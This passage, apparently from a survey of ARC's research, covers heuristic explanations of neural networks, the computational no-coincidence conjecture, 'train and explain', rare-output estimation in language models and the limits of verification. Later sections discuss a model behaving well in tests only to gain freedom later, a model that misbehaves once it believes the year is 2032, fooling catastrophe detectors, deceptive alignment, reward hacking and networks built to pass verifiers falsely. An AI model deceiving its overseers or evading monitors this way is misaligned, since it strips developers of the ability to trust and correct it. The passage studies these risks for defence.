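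Keane found that disabling almost any neuron severely reduces the network's accuracy, so an explanation can't leave out the neurons that are hard to interpret. Keane also found that the network encodes its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. As the network reads more numbers, its neuron values follow a spiral, and their position on the spiral indicates where the important numbers were. A correction about a quarter of the size distinguishes the largest number from the second-largest.

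Keane's most promising result is that the set of active ReLU neurons is fairly stable after a large number arrives. Once that set is known, the remaining steps are linear, and Keane could multiply them into one matrix for each ordered pair of positions that the two largest numbers might occupy. Ten positions give only 90 such pairs, so this could lead to the mixture of features and cases that ARC thinks is necessary. The matrices also have a simple structure. When the largest number comes before the second largest, three patterns account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in the scores. In the opposite order, one pattern accounts for 87 to 93 per cent.

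To simplify the problem, Keane set every input except the two largest to zero. The network then got every answer right. This helped show how the network works, but it also shows why the description doesn't yet explain the network's accuracy. On ordinary inputs, the network gets 4.7 per cent of answers wrong, and the smaller inputs cause those mistakes. Someone who assumed the smaller inputs never matter would estimate the accuracy at 100 per cent, which is about as far off as a typical estimate from 20 random runs.

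A mechanistic estimate would require deducing the effect of the smaller numbers from the weights. Keane reported "getting close" to an estimate of the network's accuracy but published only the description of its final state.

### Features and explanations

The 432-parameter network shows that recognising a network's features can fall far short of explaining its behavior. ARC knows what neurons 2, 4, 6, 7 and 1 represent, can derive this from the weights, and has built a working network on the same principle. That would count as a success in most interpretability research. But estimating the network's accuracy also requires knowing how often the rules fail, how the failures interact, and what the other neurons do.

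Researchers have since made bolder claims about much larger models. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi discusses work by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that most neurons in modern language models are far easier to interpret than researchers had believed. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, suggest that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Some OpenAI staff called this a historic advance, but several interpretability researchers were much less impressed. Thezvi considers the result important but says some people have oversold it.

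If the finding holds up, it could make explanations easier to write, because an algorithm would have meaningful parts to work with. But knowing a neuron's main job does little to help predict its smaller effects, and those can determine how often a network fails. For language models, nobody has come close to producing the kind of estimate ARC wants. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of randomly generated mathematics problems, which GPT-5.6 solves at a high rate. Researchers can measure that rate by running the model, but they can't predict it by analysing how the model works.

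The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sees its work on these small networks as a warm-up. Cumulant propagation would need adapting to handle trained networks, because training can make a few specific higher-order cumulants important. ARC suspects that an explanation could show which ones to track. One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag".

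## Finding an explanation during training

ARC explained its ten-parameter network by hand, but nobody has explained the one with 432 parameters. Perhaps nobody has looked in the right way, or perhaps that network has no adequate explanation. ARC's plan can work only if every trained network has a model-sized explanation and an algorithm can find it with a practical amount of compute.

### The no-coincidence principle

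ARC's reason for believing that explanations exist comes from mathematics. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asks why mathematicians feel sure of some unproved statements, such as that every digit is equally common in π. He suggests that they rely on a no-coincidence principle, which says that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if π had only finitely many 7s, there would have to be a reason. Nobody has found any trace of one, so π probably has infinitely many 7s.

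One of his examples is the number

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

which is within a million-millionth of a whole number. This looks like an accident, but number theory provides a reason. The number is the sum of a series that begins with the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and all the later terms are tiny.

Small coincidences don't need a reason. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added a million and got a prime, although only about 7 per cent of the numbers in that range are prime. He also limits the principle to "natural" statements, because anyone can make up a strange statement to fit an accident. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, hopes to replace this appeal to mathematical taste with a count of bits. Ten bits can pick out any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of happening, about ten will happen by accident, and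 only a much larger number of them happening would need a reason.

The evidence for the principle is mathematicians' experience. In *Mathematics, Religion, and Contingent Beauty*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger calls the principle an unproved and unprovable belief that most of his colleagues take for granted.

The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for the no-coincidence principle. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Two random rows of 100 entries do this about 8 per cent of the time. A 100-by-100 table has 4,950 pairs of rows, so if the pairs were independent, the expected number of suitable tables would be about 10⁻²⁴³⁰. Algebraic constructions nevertheless produce suitable tables for size 100 and many other sizes, so in those cases there is a reason.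 Mathematicians generally expect the conjecture to be true, but nobody has a simple argument for every size. If the principle is right, either the conjecture is false or there is a reason that mathematicians have missed.

### A conjecture about reversible circuits

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates never turn two different inputs into the same output. Each circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

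Random circuits should almost never have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the possible inputs, the chance that none of them does so is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For n = 10, that is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end of its input into n ones.

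The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, which runs in polynomial time and reads both the circuit and an explanation π, such that:

- For every circuit with the property, V accepts some π of polynomial length.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits then have no effect on the rest, so there are effectively only 2ⁿ chances to produce n zeros, and the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Someone who knows only that the first n bits do nothing can't tell which of these circuits have the property. ARC therefore expects V to accept them all. The conjecture permits this because such circuits are rare.

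ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits, and the surprising property was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. That version was too easy, because V could test a few random inputs without using π. The property also isn't surprising for many natural kinds of random circuit, which mostly give the same output whatever the input. In the current version, testing random inputs helps little when n is large, because only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs would reveal that a circuit lacks the property.

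If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99 per cent of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. The weaker requirement makes the conjecture plausible. However, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with an extra assumption, even a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions. If any of those stronger versions is false, then either the weakened form or the assumption is false too.

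Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by chance. Hilton says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits often had the property, though he thinks this very unlikely. Otherwise, the case for the conjecture is mostly the intuition behind Gowers's principle, which ARC says only some researchers share. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

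Even a proof of the conjecture would not give ARC everything it needs. The conjecture allows π to be much longer than the circuit, although ARC thinks a π only slightly longer would probably be enough. It also doesn't require π to describe the circuit's structure, so it could be true for a reason that has nothing to do with explanations.

### Wide random networks

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. This version requires a kind of random network whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a rare-looking pattern in the outputs might not be surprising. Random reversible circuits are already known to have this property.

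Whether a wide random network does depends on its activation function, the nonlinear rule that each neuron applies. Let k be the correlation between a neuron's values on two different inputs. With suitably scaled random weights, the correlation one layer later is

$$C(k) = c_0 + c_1 k + c_2 k^2 + c_3 k^3 + \dots$$

where the coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The constant c₀ is zero exactly when the activation function's average output is zero for standard normal inputs. If c₀ is positive, even unrelated inputs become correlated. If c₀ is zero and the function is nonlinear, correlations shrink towards zero at every layer, because k², k³ and so on are smaller in size than k.

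ReLU has a positive average because it never outputs a negative number. Subtracting that average, about 0.4, from every output fixes the problem. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, three layers of ordinary ReLU raise it to 0.61, then 0.68, then 0.74, while three layers of the shifted version lower it to 0.43, then 0.36, then 0.29. The S-shaped function tanh also has an average of zero.

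Dunbar and Aaronson state their conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that no input of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. This version seems to need a correction. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so about 37 per cent of random networks should have the property. No verifier could accept all of those and still reject 99 per cent of random networks. The property would be extremely rare if it instead required that no such input makes the first half of the outputs all negative.

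Their independence result is also weaker than the one for reversible circuits. It relies on an approximation for wide networks, and making the remaining dependence exponentially small may require exponentially wide layers. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns random weights, so even if true, it would support explanations of trained networks only by analogy.

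### Why finished weights may hide their structure

An explanation can exist and still be infeasible to find. Cryptographic program obfuscation rewrites a program so that its code is unreadable but its behavior is unchanged. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, points out that most cryptographers believe a strong form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. He describes it as hiding everything about a program except its input-output behavior. The formal guarantee is somewhat narrower. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

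An obfuscated program still has a short explanation, which consists of the original program and the random choices the obfuscator made. Anyone with both can rerun the obfuscator and confirm that it produces the same code. But recovering them from the code alone may be infeasible. Similarly, nobody knows a fast way to recover large primes from their product, but someone who watched the multiplication already knows them.

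If a network's weights hid its structure this well, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such weights. ARC worries about the worst case because it wants its estimates to stay accurate even for a network that training has shaped to fool its overseers.

ARC therefore wants to track the structure as it forms during training. Whenever the network learns something, the explaining algorithm would add it to π. The network might learn that a certain pattern in Go calls for a certain kind of move, or that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but damages the ozone layer. If the network later used the chemical in a harmful plan, the estimator could use that fact to predict the harm. Winer accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is known to be honest.

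### Train and explain

The Alignment Research Center has a version of the matching sampling principle for this plan, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed determines the network's starting weights and the random choices of training data. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed, so it can follow everything that T does, and it produces the explanation E(s). ARC conjectures that every T has a matching E for which

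$$\text{Time}(E) \le O(\text{Time}(T))$$

$$\text{average squared error} \;\le\; \varepsilon^2 \times \text{average variance of the output}$$

The second condition is the same error limit as before, except that both averages are now over training seeds as well as contexts. The other requirements on the estimator stay the same.

The original principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power. T can then choose the weights hardest to explain, and E can choose the most helpful explanation, so the principle is only the claim that a good explanation exists. "Train and explain" is the much stronger claim that anyone with enough computing power to train a network can also explain it. ARC expects the same to hold for other limits, such as memory.

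ARC says that if finding π takes as long as finding θ, the extra computation is 100 per cent of that used for training, "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". But the formal condition allows any constant multiple. If E took ten times as long as T, it would still meet the condition, and the total computation would be 11 times that of training alone. The 100 per cent figure also excludes the computation needed to make the network safer using the estimator.

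The size limit on π helps keep the search from needing too much computation. To learn π by gradient descent, an algorithm must repeatedly compute how a small change to each part of π would affect the result, and ARC wants this step to be as fast for π as it is for θ.

### A network with a trained second layer

ARC has partly worked out one case with training. The network has n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output. Before the final activation function, it computes

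$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n_1} v_k\,\sigma(w_k \cdot x)$$

where w_k holds the first-layer weights of neuron k, v_k is its second-layer weight and σ is the activation function. The first layer stays random, and gradient descent trains only the second. The inputs are standard normal, and the goal is to estimate the network's average output.

The estimator has to work for every choice of the second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer. The cumulant method for random networks could fail here because it tracks only low-order cumulants, and someone could choose second-layer weights that make the high-order cumulants larger.

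ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation consists of the polynomial's coefficients, stored in tables called tensors, one for each degree. The degree-1 table is a list of n₀ numbers, the degree-2 table is an n₀ × n₀ grid, and the degree-d table has n₀ᵈ entries.

ARC found that π has room for all the tables it needs when the required accuracy is moderate, meaning that 1/ε², the number of samples to compete with, is smaller than n₁. For example, with 10 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the tables for degrees 1 to 5 have 111,110 entries in total, while the trained layer has a million weights. ARC also believes that an algorithm can build the tables during training. Each table is a sum of contributions from the hidden neurons, each multiplied by that neuron's second-layer weight, so a change to those weights changes the table in a predictable way.

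The unsolved step is using the tables to calculate the cumulants of f, which determine the average output. If f had only a degree-1 table b and a symmetric degree-2 table A, written so that f has mean zero, then

$$\text{variance} = \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}A_{ji}$$

$$\text{third cumulant} = 6\sum_{i,j} b_i A_{ij} b_j + 8\sum_{i,j,k} A_{ij}A_{jk}A_{ki}$$

Each term multiplies copies of the tables together, matches up their indices and adds the results. With tables of every degree, there are infinitely many ways to join the copies. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For a hidden layer that is merely large, ARC was looking for ways to calculate the terms faster and to recognise early when a term is too small to matter.

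In 2025 ARC described this as substantial partial progress, but warned that the finished algorithm might be so complicated that it would be slower than sampling in practice. The setting avoids much of what makes trained networks hard to explain, because the hidden neurons never change and training only adjusts how they are combined. Still, this is the clearest example so far of what a model-sized explanation might contain, though a person would learn little from reading it.

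### Explanations as compression

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't have a general format for explanations. Its leading idea is the compression plan it sketched for matching sampling, in which the explanation π is a shorter description of the network. ARC calls a program θ efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can reconstruct θ in time proportional to its length and then run it. The intuition is that any structure that could mislead an estimator also makes the program compressible. For example, if two neurons always agree because one is a copy of the other, a description can list their weights once and mark where to repeat them.

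The time limit matters because a very short description may take far too long to use. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. It had no outside training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it exactly, but only by training it again. Winer suggests that the explanation might be a series of programs, starting with this short, slow one and becoming longer and faster.

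He also draws on a measure called sophistication. The sophistication of a string is the number of bits needed to describe a set in which the string is a typical member. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it leaves out the bits that follow no pattern. If a million bits are each independently 1 with probability 90 per cent, reproducing them exactly takes about 469,000 bits. Their sophistication is tiny, though, because "independent bits, 90 per cent ones" describes everything about them except which bits happen to be 1.

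For a trained network, the idea is to find a distribution from which its weights look like a typical random draw. Suppose the weights are random except that ten neurons are copies of ten others. The explanation would list the copies, and the estimator would treat everything else as random. This could turn explaining one unusual network into the easier problem of estimating a typical network of a certain kind. The explanation also wouldn't have to compress the patternless part of the weights.

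Nobody has an algorithm that finds such an explanation for trained networks. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity or sophistication in general. Versions with a time limit are computable, but finding the right description can still be slow. Watching the training could help, because training is itself a process that produces the weights. Winer suspects that the two ideas are connected in a way ARC doesn't yet understand.

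### Deciding what to explain

An explaining algorithm with a limited budget has to decide how to use it. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned any theory that connects the two. A search that rewards simple explanations might use its budget to work out a theory of gravity that the network doesn't use. This work could continue without limit, and the search might never reach the parts of the network that matter for safety. The algorithm also has to recognise facts that the network has only memorised, which need no further explanation.

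One reply is that training already solves a similar problem. A network has a limited number of weights, and through gradient descent it learns to store some facts separately and derive others from general rules, without anyone specifying which. If the explaining algorithm's objective closely matched the training objective, it might divide the facts in the same way.

This is encouraging but incomplete, because gradient descent only has to make the network perform well, while the explaining algorithm also has to find out why it does, even when the reason makes no difference to performance in training. A network might behave well in tests because it has learned to be helpful, or because it has learned that good behavior in tests leads to more freedom later. An explanation consisting only of "it behaves well in tests" could predict the test results just as accurately, but it would omit what matters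 most, which of these two reasons is the real one.

ARC could narrow the search by starting from a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs. The algorithm would then explain only the parts of the network that affect whether the detector flags an output. But nobody knows how to work backwards from the detector to find those parts, and a reliable enough detector may be very slow to run.

Another difficulty is that the explaining algorithm would have to start while a language model is first learning to predict text, before its developers train it for particular tasks. At that stage, the only thing to explain is why the model predicts text well, so the explanation would have to be general enough to adapt to whatever safety question comes up later. Developers who start from an existing model may have no record of its early training. They might have to train a new model from scratch, which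 could cost far more than twice as much as the extra training they had planned.

None of this shows that the search is impossible. A formal method that convincingly explained just some neural networks would probably be useful, even if the full plan failed. Starting with small networks that have precisely defined tasks might also make the harder questions more concrete, but a realistic test will eventually require a model trained on real data.

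ARC doesn't yet have an example that could settle the dispute. Winer acknowledged in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure. He said it also had no complete list of the kinds of structure a network might contain, no good way to encode them, and only a partial understanding of what an estimator should do when someone points one out. He thinks good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge step forward.

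## What a checked explanation certifies

Suppose a checker accepts a proof that one of the four-number transformers is right on at least 95 per cent of sequences. If no bug in the checker let a bad proof through, then the function defined by its 8,320 weights, computed with the arithmetic that the proof assumes, is right at least 95 per cent of the time when all 16.8 million sequences are equally likely. The result doesn't cover a copy of the network that someone has trained further, or sequences containing the number 64.

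Gross and colleagues' program computes a valid bound for any weights, so after further training the owner can run it again on the new ones, although the new bound may be worse. A verifier's certificate may no longer hold after further training, because the verifier chose the numbers stored at each leaf for the old weights, and a small change to the weights can make some of the leaves fail.

A guarantee for one input distribution sometimes carries over to another. Suppose a proof shows that the failure rate under a distribution D is at most δ, and no input is more than k times as likely in real use as it is under D. Then the failure rate in real use is at most kδ, because each failing input is at most k times as likely. If δ is one in a billion and k is a million, the real failure rate is at most one in a thousand. But if real use includes inputs that never occur under D, no value of k works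 and the guarantee doesn't cover those inputs. Developers who worry about unfamiliar inputs therefore need to prove a very small failure rate under a wide distribution.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point formats, which hold a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent the next whole number. Suppose part of a network calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The exact answer is 1, but a computer that works from left to right gets 0, while one that does the subtraction first gets 1. A proof that the result is at least ½ is therefore correct for exact arithmetic but doesn't hold on a computer that works from left to right.

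Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can break a verifier's guarantee. Given a pretrained network, their method efficiently searches for inputs that contradict the robustness claims of a complete verifier (one that can prove every true claim of the kind it handles). They also showed how to construct networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. A developer with a reason to cheat could therefore design a network to pass a check it should fail.

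*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even verifiers that have been proved sound check the wrong network. They bound the outputs of the full-precision network, but the deployed network's outputs depend on the number format and the order of operations. A proof that covered every order the hardware might use would give a looser bound. If the developer fixed the order instead, the proof would apply only to machines that follow it. Rounding is most likely to make a claim false when the claim is only just true, since a claim that holds by a wide margin will usually survive it.

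### Can anyone check the explanation?

A heuristic estimate has no equivalent of a successful check. Rerunning the estimator on the same weights θ and explanation π gives the same number, but this confirms only the calculation. The number is the best guess given the structure described in π, so if that description is wrong or leaves out something important, the second run will repeat the error.

The Alignment Research Center doesn't require the estimator to verify π, partly because its "train and explain" conjecture already implies accuracy on average over training runs. It also thinks some facts about a network have no short proof, such as the fact that a training algorithm picked the weights from an enormous number of random candidates because their average output was unusual.

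This kind of selection is why verification would multiply the estimator's running time by |θ|. In ARC's example, every setting of an architecture's weights produces a different random function. Suppose the weights take up 100 bits, the input is 20 bits long and the output is 0 or 1. A random function's average output over all of the roughly one million inputs typically differs from ½ by about 0.0005, but for the most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions the difference is about 0.006. An estimator that can't rely on π has to guess ½ for every input it hasn't run, so for that function it starts with an error of about 0.006.

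Random sampling with 17,000 runs typically has an error of about 0.004. To match that error, the estimator has to run about 350,000 inputs, which is about a third of all the inputs and 20 times as many as random sampling needs. The worst such ratio grows in proportion to |θ|, so it would be about 40 if the weights took up 200 bits, and around a billion for a network with a billion weights.

ARC's explanation is not a certificate, because nobody can verify it without repeating the search that found it. A developer could publish the random seed and the training data, and an auditor could rerun the training and explaining algorithms to confirm that they produce the same θ and π. But this would take as much compute as the original runs, and the accuracy guarantee would still be only an average over training runs. If a developer trains 1,000 networks and releases the one with the lowest estimated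 risk, that estimate is more likely than most to be too low. ARC's guarantee would cover this case only if the selection counted as part of training, so that the explaining algorithm could take it into account.

A partial check may be possible. In ARC's compression plan, the estimator would check that π reproduces the weights, which would expose a false description but not structure that π had missed.

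### Who decides what counts as harmful?

Proofs and estimates both need a formal claim, but people worry about informal concepts like sabotage and buggy code. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that formal claims are more general than they may seem. For example, one could formalise "the model writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the model's output contains any bugs, and counting the code as buggy if GPT-4's response ends with "YES". This definition is precise, but it is about GPT-4's answers, so code counts as clean if GPT-4 overlooks its bugs. The explanation then has to cover both GPT-4 and the model that wrote the code.

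ARC's catastrophe detector has the same weakness. ARC imagines the detector as a group of GPT-5s that carefully investigate whether a model is doing anything suspicious, and concedes that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. An accurate estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would then underestimate how often the model causes harm.

Mike Winer of ARC says the plan still needs a separate ingredient, "something to align to". This would be a mathematically well-defined function, perhaps slow and impractical, that scores a model's outputs or states of the world. Winer notes that no concise set of rules captures morality well, so the current ideas involve deferring to what people would conclude later. But the function must then distinguish actions that make the world better from actions that only persuade the user that they did. He considers this the most neglected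 part of ARC's agenda and expects it will be years before ARC can test any techniques for it.

The problem is harder still for proposals to guarantee the safety of AI systems in the real world. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful systems to carry proofs that they meet human specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the task into three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof depends on the world model just as a robustness proof depends on its model of arithmetic. If the world model leaves out a chemical reaction that turns a harmless product into a poison, a valid proof does not rule out people being poisoned.

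Winer's doubts about writing down morality apply equally to the safety specification. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton similarly says that solving his narrower problem, estimating the probability of a catastrophe, would still leave open how to define the catastrophe.

These objections are strongest for a general-purpose system that acts in the open world. Where engineers agree on what safe behavior means, a proof can be useful even though it doesn't establish anything about morality. Most existing proofs about neural networks are of this kind, such as those about small control systems in the 2026 verifier competition, but they are far from a guarantee about a powerful AI system.

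*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where researchers can formally specify both the inputs and the loss. A result about a simulation is exact for that simulation, but someone still has to judge how closely the simulation resembles the world.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

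Because a detector can be fooled, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that seem safe for an unusual reason. ARC compares the problem to guarding a diamond with cameras, which normally show the diamond because it is there but could also show it because someone has tampered with them.

Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and let C be the catastrophe detector, which returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. ARC would first make the detector good enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately trying to. It would then build an explanation of why C(M(x)) is usually 0 during training. A second detector, A(x), would return 1 whenever C(M(x)) is 0 for some other reason. Developers would train the model to minimise

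$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big]$$

so an output would count against the model if it looked catastrophic or if it looked safe for the wrong reason. As in ARC's plan for adversarial training, another algorithm would search for a difficult input distribution D.

Winer says a working version would fix both deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it believes it is in training, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. But nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer admits he can't explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic. In 2026 the idea was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC worked on explaining why models get a low loss.

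### Which inputs represent real use?

Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well unless it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could show it fake newspaper articles with that date, but an intelligent model might notice inconsistencies, such as a president it finds implausible, and realise that it is being tested. Hilton suggests randomising the details that the tester can't make convincing. Some combination of these might then convince the model, and the tester wouldn't have to know which one.

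The estimator wouldn't have to find that combination either. It might identify three neurons that each detect one detail, and infer from the weights that the model misbehaves if all three are active. It could then estimate how often that happens without determining what activates each neuron.

A distribution can consist of inputs that nobody knows how to produce. For example, it may be infeasible to find an input whose cryptographic hash is a long string of zeros. An estimator might still work for the set of all such inputs, but sampling would need actual examples.

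Wide distributions contain many strange inputs, and a model might accidentally do something that looks catastrophic on one of them. Wu and Hilton say that avoiding these false alarms would take a definition of catastrophe so demanding that the model couldn't meet it by accident. Someone also has to think of a distribution that includes the trigger. Hilton says that adversarial training has the same problem, since it also depends on coming up with plausible situations.

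Ordinary use raises another difficulty, because nobody can work out from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for homework help or relationship advice. Winer proposes learning this from samples of real inputs while still analysing the model mechanistically. He argues that black-box methods are safe for learning about the data but not about the model, because gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the parameters of nature in this way.

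Combining the two approaches can also make better use of the data. Suppose each input is a single number from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we want to know how often it exceeds 3. We could count the samples that exceed 3, or use the samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the answer. If the true mean is 0 and we have many samples, the second method has an expected squared error about 70 times smaller. But it relies on the inputs following a bell curve. If very large values are more common than the curve predicts, the calculated answer will be too low however many samples we collect.

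Winer's argument also works better for ordinary users than for attackers. People who write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, optimise their inputs to cause failures, and past samples may not represent what they try next. ARC has spent very little time on real data, though Winer now sees it as a set of well-defined technical questions that ARC hasn't yet got around to.

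### Estimating rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on claims and distributions that are easy to define. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and took inputs from eight distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters. Each token (a word or part of a word) was drawn independently. The rare event was the model giving one particular token the highest probability of coming next.

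The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. The tests then used 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost never produce the token in question.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, a hit on that input counts as one-thousandth of a hit. The simpler method increased the probability of individual tokens that push the model towards the target. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens that work together.

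The other two methods use the vector of values inside the model just before its output. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs would give about 4.3 billion combinations. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The last method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

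Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, while the bell curve was barely better than guessing a constant. The simpler importance sampling method did best on the smaller models, and the one using a random walk did best on the larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition uses only the model's final layer, so the comparison did not test the kind of explanation ARC wants. Hilton hopes for methods that make much more use of the earlier layers.

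Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search for examples could be useful. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives that output's probability. Also, training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which developers already do.

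Which method performs best also depends on how researchers score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's measure penalizes an estimate of zero infinitely, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a measure that allows zeros and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

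They also introduced a method that reaches the event in stages. For example, an event with probability one in a billion can be split into nine stages, each with a one in ten chance. At each stage, the method keeps the internal vectors closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies slightly. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that might be preferable for a safety check.

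Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study larger models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a given event. To do this, they train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). For events that depend on particular tokens appearing, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computation used to train the copy. The estimates are still rough. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of repeated estimates were typically within a factor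 of about 16 of the truth.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consume extreme amounts of resources. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but it must first use another language model to define a distribution over prompts. The estimated probabilities apply to that distribution, which may differ from what users type.

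*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal values without requiring anyone to trust them. The method pauses the model while it is writing many responses and uses the internal values to group them. Suppose there are 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to become harmful. The method might continue 50 copies drawn from those two, with a weight of 0.0004 each, and 50 drawn from the other 98, with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five copies in the first group and none in the second turn out harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful response is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

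Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average no matter how the method groups the responses. Misleading internal values make the estimates vary more but don't make them systematically too high or too low, whereas a misleading explanation could bias ARC's estimates without anyone noticing. But the method returns zero whenever no sampled response is harmful, and ARC wants to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have never appeared in a sample.

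## Whether the irreducibility objection is answered or moved

People who say that a network has no explanation shorter than itself may mean that no shorter description of the network exists, that nobody can find out how it behaves faster than by running it, or that no person can understand it. Lillicrap and Kording were mainly concerned with description length and human understanding, while *The limited upside of interpretability* was about running time. These claims need separate answers, because one can be true of a network when another is false.

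### Is there a shorter description?

Most strings of bits have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Anyone who shortens one of them by more than ten bits ends up with a description of at most n − 11 bits, and the number of possible descriptions that short is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-11} = 2^{\,n-10} - 1$$

Each description picks out only one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. The weights of the 432-parameter network take up 13,824 bits. If those bits had been drawn at random, they would almost certainly have no description shorter than about 13,800 bits.

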